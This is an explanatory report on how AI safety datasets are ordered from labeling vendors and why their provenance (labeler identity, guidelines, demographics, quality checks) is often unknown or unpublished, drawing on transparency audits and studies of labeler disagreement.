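# Reproducibility and opacity when AI safety data comes from labeling vendors

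## How safety data is ordered, labeled and delivered

Many research groups that build or study AI systems depend on people, called labelers, to judge what those systems write. Labelers decide whether an answer could help someone do harm, which of two answers is better, and whether a user succeeded in talking a model into misbehaving. The groups use these judgments to train models and to test whether the training worked. Much of this work goes through labeling vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Sama, which recruit labelers, manage their work and sell the finished data to clients.

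A finished label holds little information and may be just the word "harmful" in a spreadsheet cell. To interpret the label or collect it again, a researcher needs to know who chose it, which written instructions that person followed, and what the vendor or client discarded before the analysis. The dataset's provenance record documents these facts. When a group buys its labels, two or more companies each hold part of this record, and the client may not hold the largest part.

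### Four kinds of safety data

Safety data is human-made data that groups use to train a model to be safe or to test whether it is. A harm label is a labeler's verdict on whether a piece of text is harmful. For example, a labeler might mark an exchange harmful if a user asks how to read a partner's private messages and the model recommends spyware. In a preference comparison, the labeler sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. If a user asks about doubling a dose of sleeping pills, one answer might give a number of milligrams while the other explains the danger and suggests calling a pharmacist. Red-team conversations are transcripts of red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. A labeler might pose as a novelist and, over ten messages, coax the model toward a recipe for a poison. Human grades are scores that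 people give a model's answers using set criteria. For instance, a labeler might rate from 1 to 5 how well the model replied to a suicidal user.

*Locating Risk*, by Qian, Shaw and colleagues, describes labelers who mark violent content, moderate disturbing text and act out harmful behavior for red-teaming exercises. In the system card (the safety and capability report) for its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it engages workers through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but it does not name the platforms in that passage.

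Most of these judgments can't be checked against a known correct answer. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) classify "Is this content harmful?" as a subjective task and finding the objects in a photograph as a more objective one. The answer to a subjective question can depend on who labels the data and how the question is worded.

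Groups often use human preference comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses. Those scores then guide the training of another model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard method. The group takes a language model and adds a layer that outputs a single number, r, for each response. It feeds in both answers from a comparison and adjusts the model to reduce the loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the two answers score the same, the labeler's actual choice gets a probability of 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no labeler has read, and the group trains its main model to write answers that score well. Labelers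 often record how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but groups commonly reduce this to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The formula has no term for who the labelers were or what instructions they had, though both helped determine every score.

### Open platforms and managed vendors

Researchers who want labels can recruit the labelers themselves on an open platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, where they post the task, set the pay, write the instructions and decide who may take part. According to Prolific's *End-to-end evaluation and training data. Managed for you*, the company has more than 300,000 verified participants and over 300 attributes for screening them. The researchers know which screens they applied and can record which participant gave which answer.

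A managed vendor recruits and trains labelers and checks their work for the research group. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the campaign group Privacy International, distinguishes general marketplaces for small online jobs from companies dedicated to labeling. The two can look much alike to a labeler, since both may offer paid tasks through a website. The difference is large for the research group, because a managed vendor makes most of the decisions about the labelers.

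The company that signs a labeling contract may not be the one that recruits the labelers. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm, reports that Surge AI finds its labelers, more than a million people in 50 countries, through a subsidiary called Data Annotation (DataAnnotation.Tech), whose website does not mention Surge by name. Scale AI built two worker platforms, Remotasks for image work and Outlier for language models. Privacy International recounts that in 2023 The Verge found Kenyan labelers on Remotasks who did not know that Scale owned it. Some had no idea what their labels were for, and the projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst". Sama, by contrast, directly employed the people who labeled abusive text for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022, in offices in Nairobi.

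Some labelers still don't know who their client is. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI systems, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya who joined a project at the vendor Mercor. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and her managers spoke only of "the client". A research group that gets its data this way may know just as little about the people who labeled it.

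Platforms and vendors have also become harder to tell apart. Prolific now sells a managed service that runs from choosing labelers to delivering data and includes safety testing and red teaming. Snorkel AI sells finished datasets and does not charge for labor. Its chief executive told Reuters that human experts design the tasks and scoring criteria while AI automates much of the quality assurance (CNA, *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*). Buyers of such data also have to find out which judgments came from people.

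In late 2026 the main American vendors are Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake, Turing and micro1, with Snorkel growing quickly. Mercor says it reached a valuation of $20 billion in November, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Surge reported revenue of $1.2 billion for 2024, and Scale had $870 million that year. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025. China also has a fast-growing group of suppliers, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese trade report. One of them, UniPat, was reportedly in talks in September at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Most of Surge's customers also hold contracts with its rivals, according to Contrary Research, so the safety data behind one model can come from several vendors, each with its own labelers and files.

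### One order, step by step

A research group that wants to know how often a model gives harmful answers might order harm labels from a managed vendor for 10,000 prompt-response pairs, each consisting of a user's prompt and the model's reply. Three labelers will mark each pair harmful or not harmful, for a total of 30,000 judgments. Eckman and colleagues give about three labels per item as typical of large labeling jobs. The group will use the majority vote as the pair's label, since three votes on two options cannot tie.

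The group first tells the vendor how many pairs it has, what sort of labelers it wants, and when it needs the results. Only the group knows how it picked the 10,000 pairs and which version of the model wrote the replies. Getting a good vendor to accept the order may take some effort. Lambert calls buying preference data a "who-you-know game" in which vendors favor large budgets and influential customers, and often discount the first batches to win repeat business. The two sides then sign a contract, and both keep a copy that outsiders rarely see. Lambert warns that the default terms often prohibit the buyer from openly releasing the data, though his is one practitioner's account and he gives no count of such contracts. A group that overlooks the clause can lose the right to publish its 30,000 judgments before labeling begins.

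Guidelines are the written instructions, examples and corrections that labelers receive. According to Lambert, the buyer and the vendor agree on them after settling the contract, and the documents are intricate, with many corner cases and priorities. For harm labels, the corner cases are the hard part. Labelers need to know, for example, whether a bomb recipe is harmful if a character recites it in a short story with one ingredient wrong, or whether a reply is harmful if the model refuses the request but repeats the slur it contained. Both sides should have the agreed text. The vendor may also turn it into training material or quizzes, which the buyer has no guarantee of seeing.

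The vendor now finds the labelers. Data Annotation gives applicants tests that mimic the job. Mercor interviewed Katya with an AI system called Melvin, then required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. The range of pay suggests how varied the labelers are. Data Annotation advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work in August 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour. The vendor or its subsidiary holds the resulting list of people who applied and passed, along with their countries, languages, test scores and pay. The research group may get a one-line description of the workforce, or more if its contract asked for it.

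A careful order includes a pilot, in which labelers mark a small set, say 200 of the 10,000 pairs. The group reads the results, looks for pairs on which labelers disagreed, and rewrites the unclear parts of the guidelines. Eckman and colleagues recommend that labelers also pass a test on a "gold set", items for which the researchers have already fixed the right answer, before they start the real work. They present this as better than the common practice of giving labelers a PDF, starting production immediately without feedback, and checking quality only after the data is in. (Gordon works for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in careful recruitment.) The pilot produces early labels, questions from labelers and at least two versions of the guidelines. Those versions are worth keeping because labelers in the pilot and in the fourth week may have been answering different questions.

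The vendor then produces the data, usually in batches. Lambert describes a typical preference-data contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyer and vendor use the first weeks to calibrate, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of those early batches for poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should visibly improve the model. Preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so the answers that labelers compare can change between batches as the buyer updates the model. The 10,000 pairs in the example are an easier case because they are fixed.

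Working conditions can also change in the middle of an order. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a freelancer using the name Victoria recounts how the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task while the number of labelers on the project tripled. Work that ran over the limit was no longer paid. This is one worker's account, and the client knew of the change because it set the limit. A reader of the finished dataset would know only if someone had recorded it. Katya's first project, which she joined through a Slack channel with several hundred others, paused after two days and ended within a week or so. Production generates the most detailed information of the whole order: each judgment, the labeler who made it, the time it took, the version of the guidelines in force, and any advice supervisors gave in chat. Nearly all of this is stored on the vendor's systems.

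Vendors check labels as they are produced. Contrary Research reports that Surge uses hidden quizzes, manual review and machine-learning systems to monitor its labelers. At Mercor, Katya's work went to other workers for review. When a labeler fails a check, the vendor can remove that person and have someone else redo the work. Suppose the vendor in the example collects 33,000 judgments, rejects 3,000 and delivers the 30,000 the contract requires. Only the vendor knows that the other 3,000 exist and why it rejected them.

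The format of the delivered file determines how much of the labeling record the customer receives. The simplest file has 10,000 rows, each with a pair and its majority label, so a unanimous verdict looks the same as a two-to-one split. A fuller file has 30,000 rows, one for each labeler's judgment, with a pseudonymous labeler number, the date and the version of the guidelines. The fuller file costs the vendor little extra if it has kept the data anyway, but a group that did not specify it in the contract has no particular claim to it. Lambert writes that some vendors failed to deliver even what they had contracted until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

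The research group then cleans the file. It removes duplicates and damaged rows, may drop labelers who disagree with everyone else, and merges the votes. Developers who buy training data can also test its value by training one model with it and one without. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese model developers now run such comparisons, calculate the return on their spending, and blacklist suppliers that deliver messy data. Lambert thinks buyers probably spend millions of dollars on data that never reaches the final model. The research group makes the cleaning decisions itself, usually in its own code, so it can describe them in full, but it can't do so for the recruitment tests and hidden quizzes.

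### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means running the same analysis again on the same data. Replication means collecting new labels or new data by the same method and testing whether the result holds. (Some disciplines use the two words the other way round.)

Suppose the majority votes mark 1,200 of the 10,000 pairs harmful, and the group publishes a rate of 12%. To reproduce the figure, an outsider needs the file and the cleaning code. The outsider merges the votes, counts the harmful pairs, and either gets 1,200 or finds a mistake. A contract that bars the group from sharing the file prevents this check. If the group can share the file, the outsider needs no help from the vendor, because the check reuses the existing votes. For the same reason, it cannot show whether different labelers would have agreed.

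Replication requires much more. A second team has to recruit comparable labelers, give them the same guidelines, apply the same checks, and collect three new judgments on each pair. Suppose its result is 17%. If the judgments were independent, chance alone would seldom move a figure based on 10,000 pairs by more than about one percentage point, so the gap would point to some difference in method. But if a few labelers did most of the work, the judgments may not be independent, and replacing those labelers could change the figure. The team can check for this only if the original file includes labeler numbers, and it can compare the guidelines only if it has the version the original labelers used.

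The group that placed the order can have the same problem. It has the 30,000 judgments and can recount them. But if it takes the same 10,000 pairs to a second vendor, it cannot pass on the first vendor's entrance test, quiz questions or reasons for dropping people, because it never received them.

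## What research groups do not know, and what they do not publish

A paper that uses the 10,000 harm labels might say only that three trained labelers from a professional vendor marked each pair. Readers would not learn which countries the labelers lived in. They also could not tell whether the research group had a list of countries and left it out to save space, or never received one from the vendor.

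Information about the labeling is unpublished if the research group has it but does not report it, and unknown if the group does not have it. A reader may be able to get unpublished information by emailing the group, even years later, if someone kept the files. If the group never had the information, it can only forward the email to the vendor, which has no obligation to reply and may have closed the project long ago. Even the vendor cannot look up the day a supervisor changed the advice in a chat channel if nobody recorded it.

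Missing information about labelers also limits how a group can check its own result. If the group knows that 40% of the judgments came from one country, it can exclude them and see whether the 12% harm rate changes, even if it never publishes the labelers' locations. It cannot run this check without knowing where the labelers live.

### The list of websites

In July 2025, Business Insider reported on a Surge AI spreadsheet listing websites that labelers could and could not use when working on Anthropic's models. Anthropic said Surge AI had made the document "without our involvement".

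A list of the sources labelers may consult can change the data. Suppose a labeler has to judge whether a model's warning about mixing two medicines is accurate. If the labeler may consult a hospital's website but not a patients' forum, a warning that matches the hospital's advice will look well supported, while one based on patients' reports may look invented. A second team would need the list to replicate the labels.

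If Anthropic's account is accurate, the list was unknown to the company, which therefore could not have published it. But before the article, an outsider who noticed that Anthropic's public documents contained no rules about websites could not have told from this whether no such rules existed, Anthropic had them and kept them private, or only Surge had them.

The case is not fully settled. The account rests on Anthropic's word, and a client has an obvious interest in distancing itself from a vendor's embarrassing document. The quoted statement also covers only who made the spreadsheet. It does not rule out that Anthropic gave Surge a broader instruction about sources, which Surge then turned into a list of sites. If so, Anthropic did not publish the instruction and did not know about the list, and a reader would have needed both to understand why labelers avoided a particular site. A similar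 gap could arise in an ordinary order when a vendor writes training material from the agreed guidelines.

Some of Surge's safety guidelines also became public through a leak, but journalists won't find every spreadsheet. Three audits give a wider view of what researchers and companies report. All three measure what is missing from public documents, which is easier than finding out why it is missing.

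### Gaps in research papers

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers describe human labeling in natural language processing (NLP). They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the field's main venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms such as "human evaluation" and "crowdworker". Of the 1,995 papers they found, 1,603 contained labeling they could analyze. They counted labeling tasks instead of papers, 2,667 in total, because one paper might have students mark hate speech and crowdworkers rate summaries under different instructions.

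A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper and filled in a form with 26 categories for every task. To check its work, the researchers completed the same form by hand for 72 tasks in 41 other papers. Two people coded each task independently and settled disagreements through discussion or with a third coder. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, while the two people matched each other 79.2% of the time. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the model scored 0.61 and the people 0.59. The model was about as reliable as a person, but two people reading the same paper disagreed about what it reported about a fifth of the time.

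In these papers, authors usually reported how they recruited labelers (90.4% of tasks), the labelers' expertise (86.5%) and the number of items (86.0%). They much less often released the guidelines (34.1%), gave the labelers' language proficiency (24.0%) or described their training (18.7%).

Some of these percentages depend heavily on the coding rules. An author could satisfy the recruitment category just by calling the labelers "crowdworkers". The form had categories for crowdworkers, the paper's own authors, other named groups and mixtures of these, but none for vendors. A paper could therefore count among the 90.4% without naming the company that supplied its labelers.

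The figure for training has a different problem. Coders entered "No" both when a paper did not discuss training and when it stated that there was none. So 18.7% is the share of tasks for which papers described some training, and the share for which they addressed training at all is at least that high. Knowing that there was no training would help someone trying to replicate the labels, but coders recorded it the same way as missing information.

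The guidelines figure, by contrast, may be too high. Human coders were told to count guidelines only if someone could realistically repeat the task with them. Under its looser prompt, the model could also count a link that might no longer work, or an author's statement that the guidelines were available. The human coders also agreed on this category for only 66.2% of tasks, with an alpha of 0.33. The figure therefore supports only a rough estimate of about a third, possibly fewer.

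Researchers probably knew most of the missing information but didn't publish it. Those who hire students or post jobs on an open platform usually write the guidelines themselves and know whether they held a practice session. If they don't report these details, it is likely because they lacked space or interest, or because no reviewer asked. The audit therefore suggests that a field can lose much of its provenance record even when no vendor is involved. When a vendor is involved, more is lost because some of the facts never reach the people who write the paper.

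Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting was not systematically better overall for subjective and social topics, which include toxicity, hate speech and bias, though authors reported recruitment and language proficiency slightly more often. One might expect fuller reporting on these topics because a labeler's background can directly affect the answer. The researchers also found that authors left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often for tasks in which people judged a model's output than for tasks that created a dataset. This is a bad sign for safety tests, where human grades are often the main support for a claim about a model.

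To track changes over time, Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of relevant details reported, so a task with 8 of 16 reported scores 0.5. For subjective tasks, the relevant details also include labelers' age, gender, country of birth, country of residence and political orientation. The researchers then tested whether scores jumped in 2022, when the field's conferences introduced a checklist asking authors to consider their data, labeling and ethics.

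The researchers found no clear jump in scores. Scores had climbed steadily from 2018 to 2021, rose modestly in 2022, and then improved more slowly than before. The growing number of model evaluations, which were reported less thoroughly, could have lowered the average. But scores for evaluations and for new datasets leveled off at about the same time, so the changing mix cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that the checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading. There was no comparable group of conferences without a checklist, so the data cannot show what would have happened without one.

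The audit covers NLP papers in general, not safety research specifically, and none of its figures are specific to labels bought from vendors. Its search terms probably favored papers that mention human labeling prominently, so reporting across the whole field may be worse. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also warn against assuming that a practice was skipped because a paper does not describe it. For example, labelers may have spent two weeks in training that the paper never mentions.

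### Gaps in companies' own documents

Companies that build the largest models describe them mostly in technical reports and system cards, few of which go through conference review. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched such documents on six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The survey lists about two dozen versions, from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-5 in August 2025. He describes the relevant facts as hard to find, since they may be in the appendix of a 100-page report or in another document it cites.

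Chalkidis asked ten questions about each family. Some concern the goals of training, such as who chose them and which takes priority when two conflict. Others concern the human data: what labelers did, how the company hired and prepared them, how it chose the prompts, whether it filtered the results, how much data it collected, how it used that data, and whether it published any. The question about hiring covers vendors, pilots, screening, demographics, the number of labelers, and their training.

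The companies explained the form of the task fairly well, for example whether labelers compared two answers or edited one. They also mostly explained how they used the data in training. They gave limited detail on how they selected and trained labelers and how the labelers' backgrounds might have affected the data, and they documented the choice of prompts and the filtering poorly. NLP authors similarly describe the task much more fully than the people and process. The use of vendors may explain some of the missing detail about labelers, since clients pay vendors to handle hiring and training. But it can't explain all the gaps, because companies choose their own prompts and documented those poorly too.

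Chalkidis also criticizes recent documents in particular for not disclosing how companies collected human feedback. If he is right, an early paper about a model family is a poor guide to its current labelers. His survey is a single-author working paper that describes patterns without counting them, so it has no percentage to compare with the 18.7% for training in NLP papers. The developers he left out include Mistral and DeepSeek. He excluded Mistral because its documents did not meaningfully discuss these practices, so the six families he covered may be better documented than average.

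*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Princeton compile the index. Seven companies submitted reports about their flagship models, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases. They resolved the rest by discussion, then gave the companies a chance to respond.

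Three of the 100 indicators concern people who make data for a model:

- **Sources.** The company names its five largest sources of new human-made data. A vendor such as Scale AI counts as a source.
- **Instructions.** The company publishes the instructions it gave to each of those sources.
- **Labor practices.** For each source, the company gives the labelers' pay, any country where at least a quarter of them are located, and the protections they have.

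IBM earned all three points. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none. The three indicators belong to a group of 12 on how companies acquire data, and the published totals for that group limit what other companies could have earned. AI21 Labs met 11 of the 12, so it earned at least two of the three points. OpenAI met one, so it earned at most one. Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek met two each, so they earned at most two. Google and Meta met four each and Writer met seven, so each could have earned anywhere from none to three. On average, companies met 31% of the 12.

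Even a full score would leave gaps in the provenance record. The instructions indicator covers what the developer told the vendor, but not what the vendor told its labelers. By Anthropic's account, the company could have published every instruction it gave Surge and the list of websites would still have been missing. The labor indicator requires a company to name only countries with at least a quarter of the labelers, so if a vendor's labelers are spread evenly over ten countries, the company need not name any. The indicators also cover only data used to build a model, so they leave out the people who grade its answers in a safety test.

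### Credit for not knowing

Earlier editions of the index sometimes asked developers for facts that only another company had. A developer that rents its computers, for example, may not know how much electricity they use. In 2025 the researchers changed the rule so that a developer can earn the point by stating that it does not have a fact and naming the party it depends on for it. A developer can generally also earn the point by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. For labor practices, the scoring notes give the point to a developer that says it is not aware of them.

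This is the only one of the three audits that gives companies a reason to distinguish what they do not know from what they do not publish. If a developer wrote "Vendor A recruits our labelers and has not told us what it pays them," outsiders would learn that the developer had not considered pay when it judged the quality of the data, and they would know to ask Vendor A.

Under this rule, a developer that admits it never asked its vendor about pay can earn the same point as one that asks and publishes the answer, and it avoids the embarrassment of a low figure. This is a problem if readers take the score as a measure of what the public knows about labelers. The rule is reasonable as a measure of candor, because without it a developer that admits to a gap would score no better than one that stays silent. Reporting the admissions separately would mostly solve the problem, but for now readers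 cannot tell from a point for labor practices alone whether anyone has described those practices.

According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which explains each score, Anthropic stated that its human-made data comes from internal teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors", and called further details proprietary. A company knows which vendors it pays, so this is an unusual case in which the reader can be sure that the information is known but unpublished. Anthropic earned no point under the rule because it cited competition and intellectual property, and did not claim that it lacked the names or that a contract prevented it from giving them.

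It is harder to tell whether Anthropic lacks the missing labeler instructions or has them and does not publish them. Anthropic had described instructions to labelers in earlier research, but the scorers could not tell whether it still used them with its largest sources, so they gave no credit. They found a good deal about labor protections but nothing about pay. Anthropic may know what its vendors pay, or it may have agreed on a price for finished data and let the vendors set wages. It did not submit its own report in 2025, so the fact that it never said it lacked the pay figures is only weak evidence that it had them.

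The average company score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This drop is a poor measure of growing secrecy because the researchers wrote 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged, made several stricter and scored a different set of companies. Participation is easier to compare, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. One company that declined told the researchers that its team was too busy. Another said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers, though the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all have that focus.

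A company may also say nothing about labelers because it used none. Wan and colleagues recount that in the 2024 edition, several companies clarified that they used no human labor to create their training data. Before that, a reader might have taken their silence about labelers for secrecy.

### Labelers in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources of training data. As quoted by Stanford CRFM, the card also states that Anthropic will work only with data work platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow safe workplace practices. The card refers readers to Anthropic's standard supplier agreement, which requires crowd work vendors to meet minimum expectations for workers' wellbeing and to consider additional best practices.

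The public agreement is more than many clients offer. Outsiders can read some of the terms Anthropic sets for its vendors, but they can't check whether a vendor follows them. They also can't determine from the phrase "fair and ethical compensation" how much a labeler earned per hour for reading threats.

Neither the Claude 4 card nor the 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 names the platforms in its passage on these workers. Readers cannot tell from these passages whether Anthropic changed vendors between the models, or whether any of the people who judged Claude 4's answers also judged those of Opus 5. Anthropic must know whether it changed vendors, but it may have no way of knowing whether the same people worked on both models, because the vendors hold the lists of labelers.

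## Who did the labeling

A vendor's list of labelers could show how many people produced the data, where they live, which languages and subjects they know, and what backgrounds and opinions they have. Even a full list might not show whether the person who passed the entrance test also did the work. Each of these facts would let a reader check a different aspect of a safety result.

### How many people

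The 30,000 harm judgments in the example order could have come from 30 people or 3,000. The number of people matters because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other, as when a strict labeler is usually strict from one item to the next. Survey statisticians allow for this with a "design effect" of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person.

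Suppose ρ, the correlation between judgments by the same labeler, is 0.02, and labelers mark 12% of what they see as harmful. If 30 labelers make 1,000 judgments each, the design effect is about 21, so the 30,000 judgments give about as much information as 1,430 independent ones, and the margin of error is 1.7 percentage points. If 3,000 labelers make ten judgments each, the equivalent is about 25,400 independent judgments and the margin is 0.4 points. If a paper reports only the total of 30,000 judgments, readers can't tell which margin applies.

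A reader with pseudonymous labeler numbers could do this calculation, or remove one labeler at a time and see whether the harm rate changes. The same check matters for red teaming, where a few people may write many of the attacks. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, propose a way to determine how many labelers each item needs. They draw three labelers at random for each item, calculate how well those three agree, and repeat the draw 100 times. They then try four labelers, five and so on, until the agreement score barely changes from one draw to the next. This test does not work on an order with three judgments per pair, because there is only one way to draw three labelers from three.

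### Location, language and expertise

A labeler's country can affect what counts as harm. Advice on carrying pepper spray is ordinary in most of the United States, but in Britain it encourages a crime. If labelers disagreed about such a reply and those who marked it harmful were all British, the disagreement would look like carelessness to a reader who didn't know the labelers' locations.

A labeler's country is a poor guide to how well they know English, because someone in Lagos or Mumbai may have had all their schooling in English. Proficiency matters most for slang, sarcasm and veiled threats. Readers who knew each labeler's first language could compare first-language and second-language speakers on those items.

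Labelers' expertise matters when a dangerous answer can sound safe, such as a confident reply about mixing two medicines. If pharmacists and other labelers disagree about such replies, the other labelers' votes mostly measure how safe an answer sounds. A reader could test this by recounting the medical pairs with only the pharmacists' votes.

Even published facts about labelers can mislead when repeated out of context. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that half of OpenAI's labelers are Filipino or Bangladeshi and that Anthropic's are largely white. They take both statements from another paper. The OpenAI figure probably comes from a voluntary survey that only 19 labelers answered, reported in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Three years later, it reads like a description of all of OpenAI's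 labelers.

### Background and harm judgments

Several studies have found that labelers from different groups judge the same text differently. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues asked politically and demographically diverse Americans to rate the toxicity of social media posts. In the larger of their two studies, 641 people rated the same small set of posts. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Changing the labelers could therefore change which posts are marked toxic, even if the dataset's average toxicity stayed the same.

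Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited 1,484 people to match the US population in sex, age and race, and collected 45,000 judgments across four tasks. Black participants rated comments as more offensive than other groups did, and people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people. Men and women did not differ significantly on offensiveness. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, in which labelers' social and political attitudes affected whether they marked text as sexist or misogynistic.

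These studies used comments and posts, while the DICES dataset, which Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, covers conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States, recruited for a balance of gender, age and ethnicity, each rated all 350 conversations. Because everyone rated the same conversations, researchers can compare groups without worrying that one group was given worse ones. An ordinary labeling order, with three labelers per pair, has too few labelers to compare groups on individual pairs.

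Rastogi and colleagues used a similar design for images in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception* (2024). They had 630 people, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, rate about 1,000 generated images. Groups differed significantly in how severe they thought the harm was, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The ratings also differed substantially from those of experts trained on a specific safety policy. The group differences did not match those earlier studies had found for text, so researchers can't assume that a correction for one kind of safety data will work for another.

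There is also good evidence that demographics reveal little about an individual labeler. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski et al., 2023) trained models to predict each labeler's judgments of toxic content. Adding components for the labelers' demographic groups did not significantly improve the predictions. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski et al., 2025) trained language models on five subjective tasks. Giving the models labelers' demographics improved their predictions, but mostly because the models learned the habits of particular people. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) found that demographic, social and behavioral facts about labelers explained less than 10% of the variation in judgments in existing subjective datasets.

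Both sets of findings can be right. Suppose group A marks 40% of borderline replies as harmful and group B marks 50%. In a pool split evenly between them, group membership explains only about 1% of the variance in individual judgments, so it barely helps predict one person's vote. But if a vendor replaces a pool from group A with one from group B, the share of harmful votes rises by ten points. Majority voting widens the gap. If each reply gets three independent votes and everyone in a group is equally likely to mark any borderline reply as harmful, the share of replies that a majority marks as harmful rises from 35% to 50%.

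Labelers' backgrounds should matter most when a vendor's pool leans heavily toward one group, many items are borderline, and the guidelines leave hard cases to the labeler. A research group that wants to know whether labelers changed its result would learn more from pseudonymous labeler IDs than from a table of ages and genders, because the IDs also capture individual differences that demographics miss. Demographics are more useful for recruiting a comparable second pool.

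### Unqualified and substituted labelers

All of this assumes that the people on the list are who the vendor thinks they are. In 2025 the magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI program that trained Google's AI systems. According to Futurism's account of the investigation, the program was supposed to be staffed by experts in relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors instead flooded it with what the documents called spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes." Many of the spammers still got paid. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, an essay on sociologist Antonio Casilli's website, also describes mass hiring without proper vetting in Scale's expert programs, but it adds little independent confirmation because it also draws on the leaked documents.

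The case concerns one vendor and general training work, and it gives no error rate for safety data. But it shows why a paper that describes its labelers as "experts" should report what share of them had proved a qualification, and to whom.

A qualified worker can pass the test and then let someone else do the labeling, so vendors also check identity. Scale's Outlier platform requires its more than 900,000 freelancers to submit identity documents and a video of their face to an outside verification firm, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. The privacy group noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The research collective DiPLab found that the recorded data could be turned into a video replay of a session. Scale called the claims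 unfounded and said that workers had consented to practices it disclosed, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*.

Such files would be strong evidence of who did the work, whether or not the tracking is legal, but outsiders are unlikely to see them. Four workers asked Outlier for copies of their own data between December 2025 and May 2026, and according to the complaints, none received an answer.

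An identity check also can't show whether the right person is trying. One contractor who had trained models for several companies told the news site 404 Media that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Random answers can bias the results as well as add noise. If careful labelers would mark 12% of replies harmful and one judgment in ten is a coin flip, the measured share rises to 15.8%. A second team with more diligent labelers would get a lower rate and might conclude that the model had become safer.

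### Labelers who use language models

A labeler can also hand the work to a chatbot. The first estimate of how often this happens came from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts and trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's. The classifier gave 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) a probability above 50% of being machine-written, and 15 (33%) a probability above 98%. Keystroke logs showed that five people typed their whole summary without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five summaries as human. This suggests few false alarms, though five is a very small sample.

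In a later, larger study on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated in July 2023 that about a third of 168 people used a language model for the same kind of summary. They then split 720 people among nine versions of the task. With no restrictions, the estimate was 27.6%. When they told people directly not to use language models and showed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy, the estimate fell to 15.9%.

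Estimates of language model use depend heavily on how researchers measure it. In the unrestricted version, the classifier's estimate was 27.6%, but only 15.8% of people admitted to using a language model. Based on stricter signs, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting in leftovers from ChatGPT's web page, the figure was 10.9%. Across all versions, only 11 of the 31 people who showed these stricter signs admitted to using a language model.

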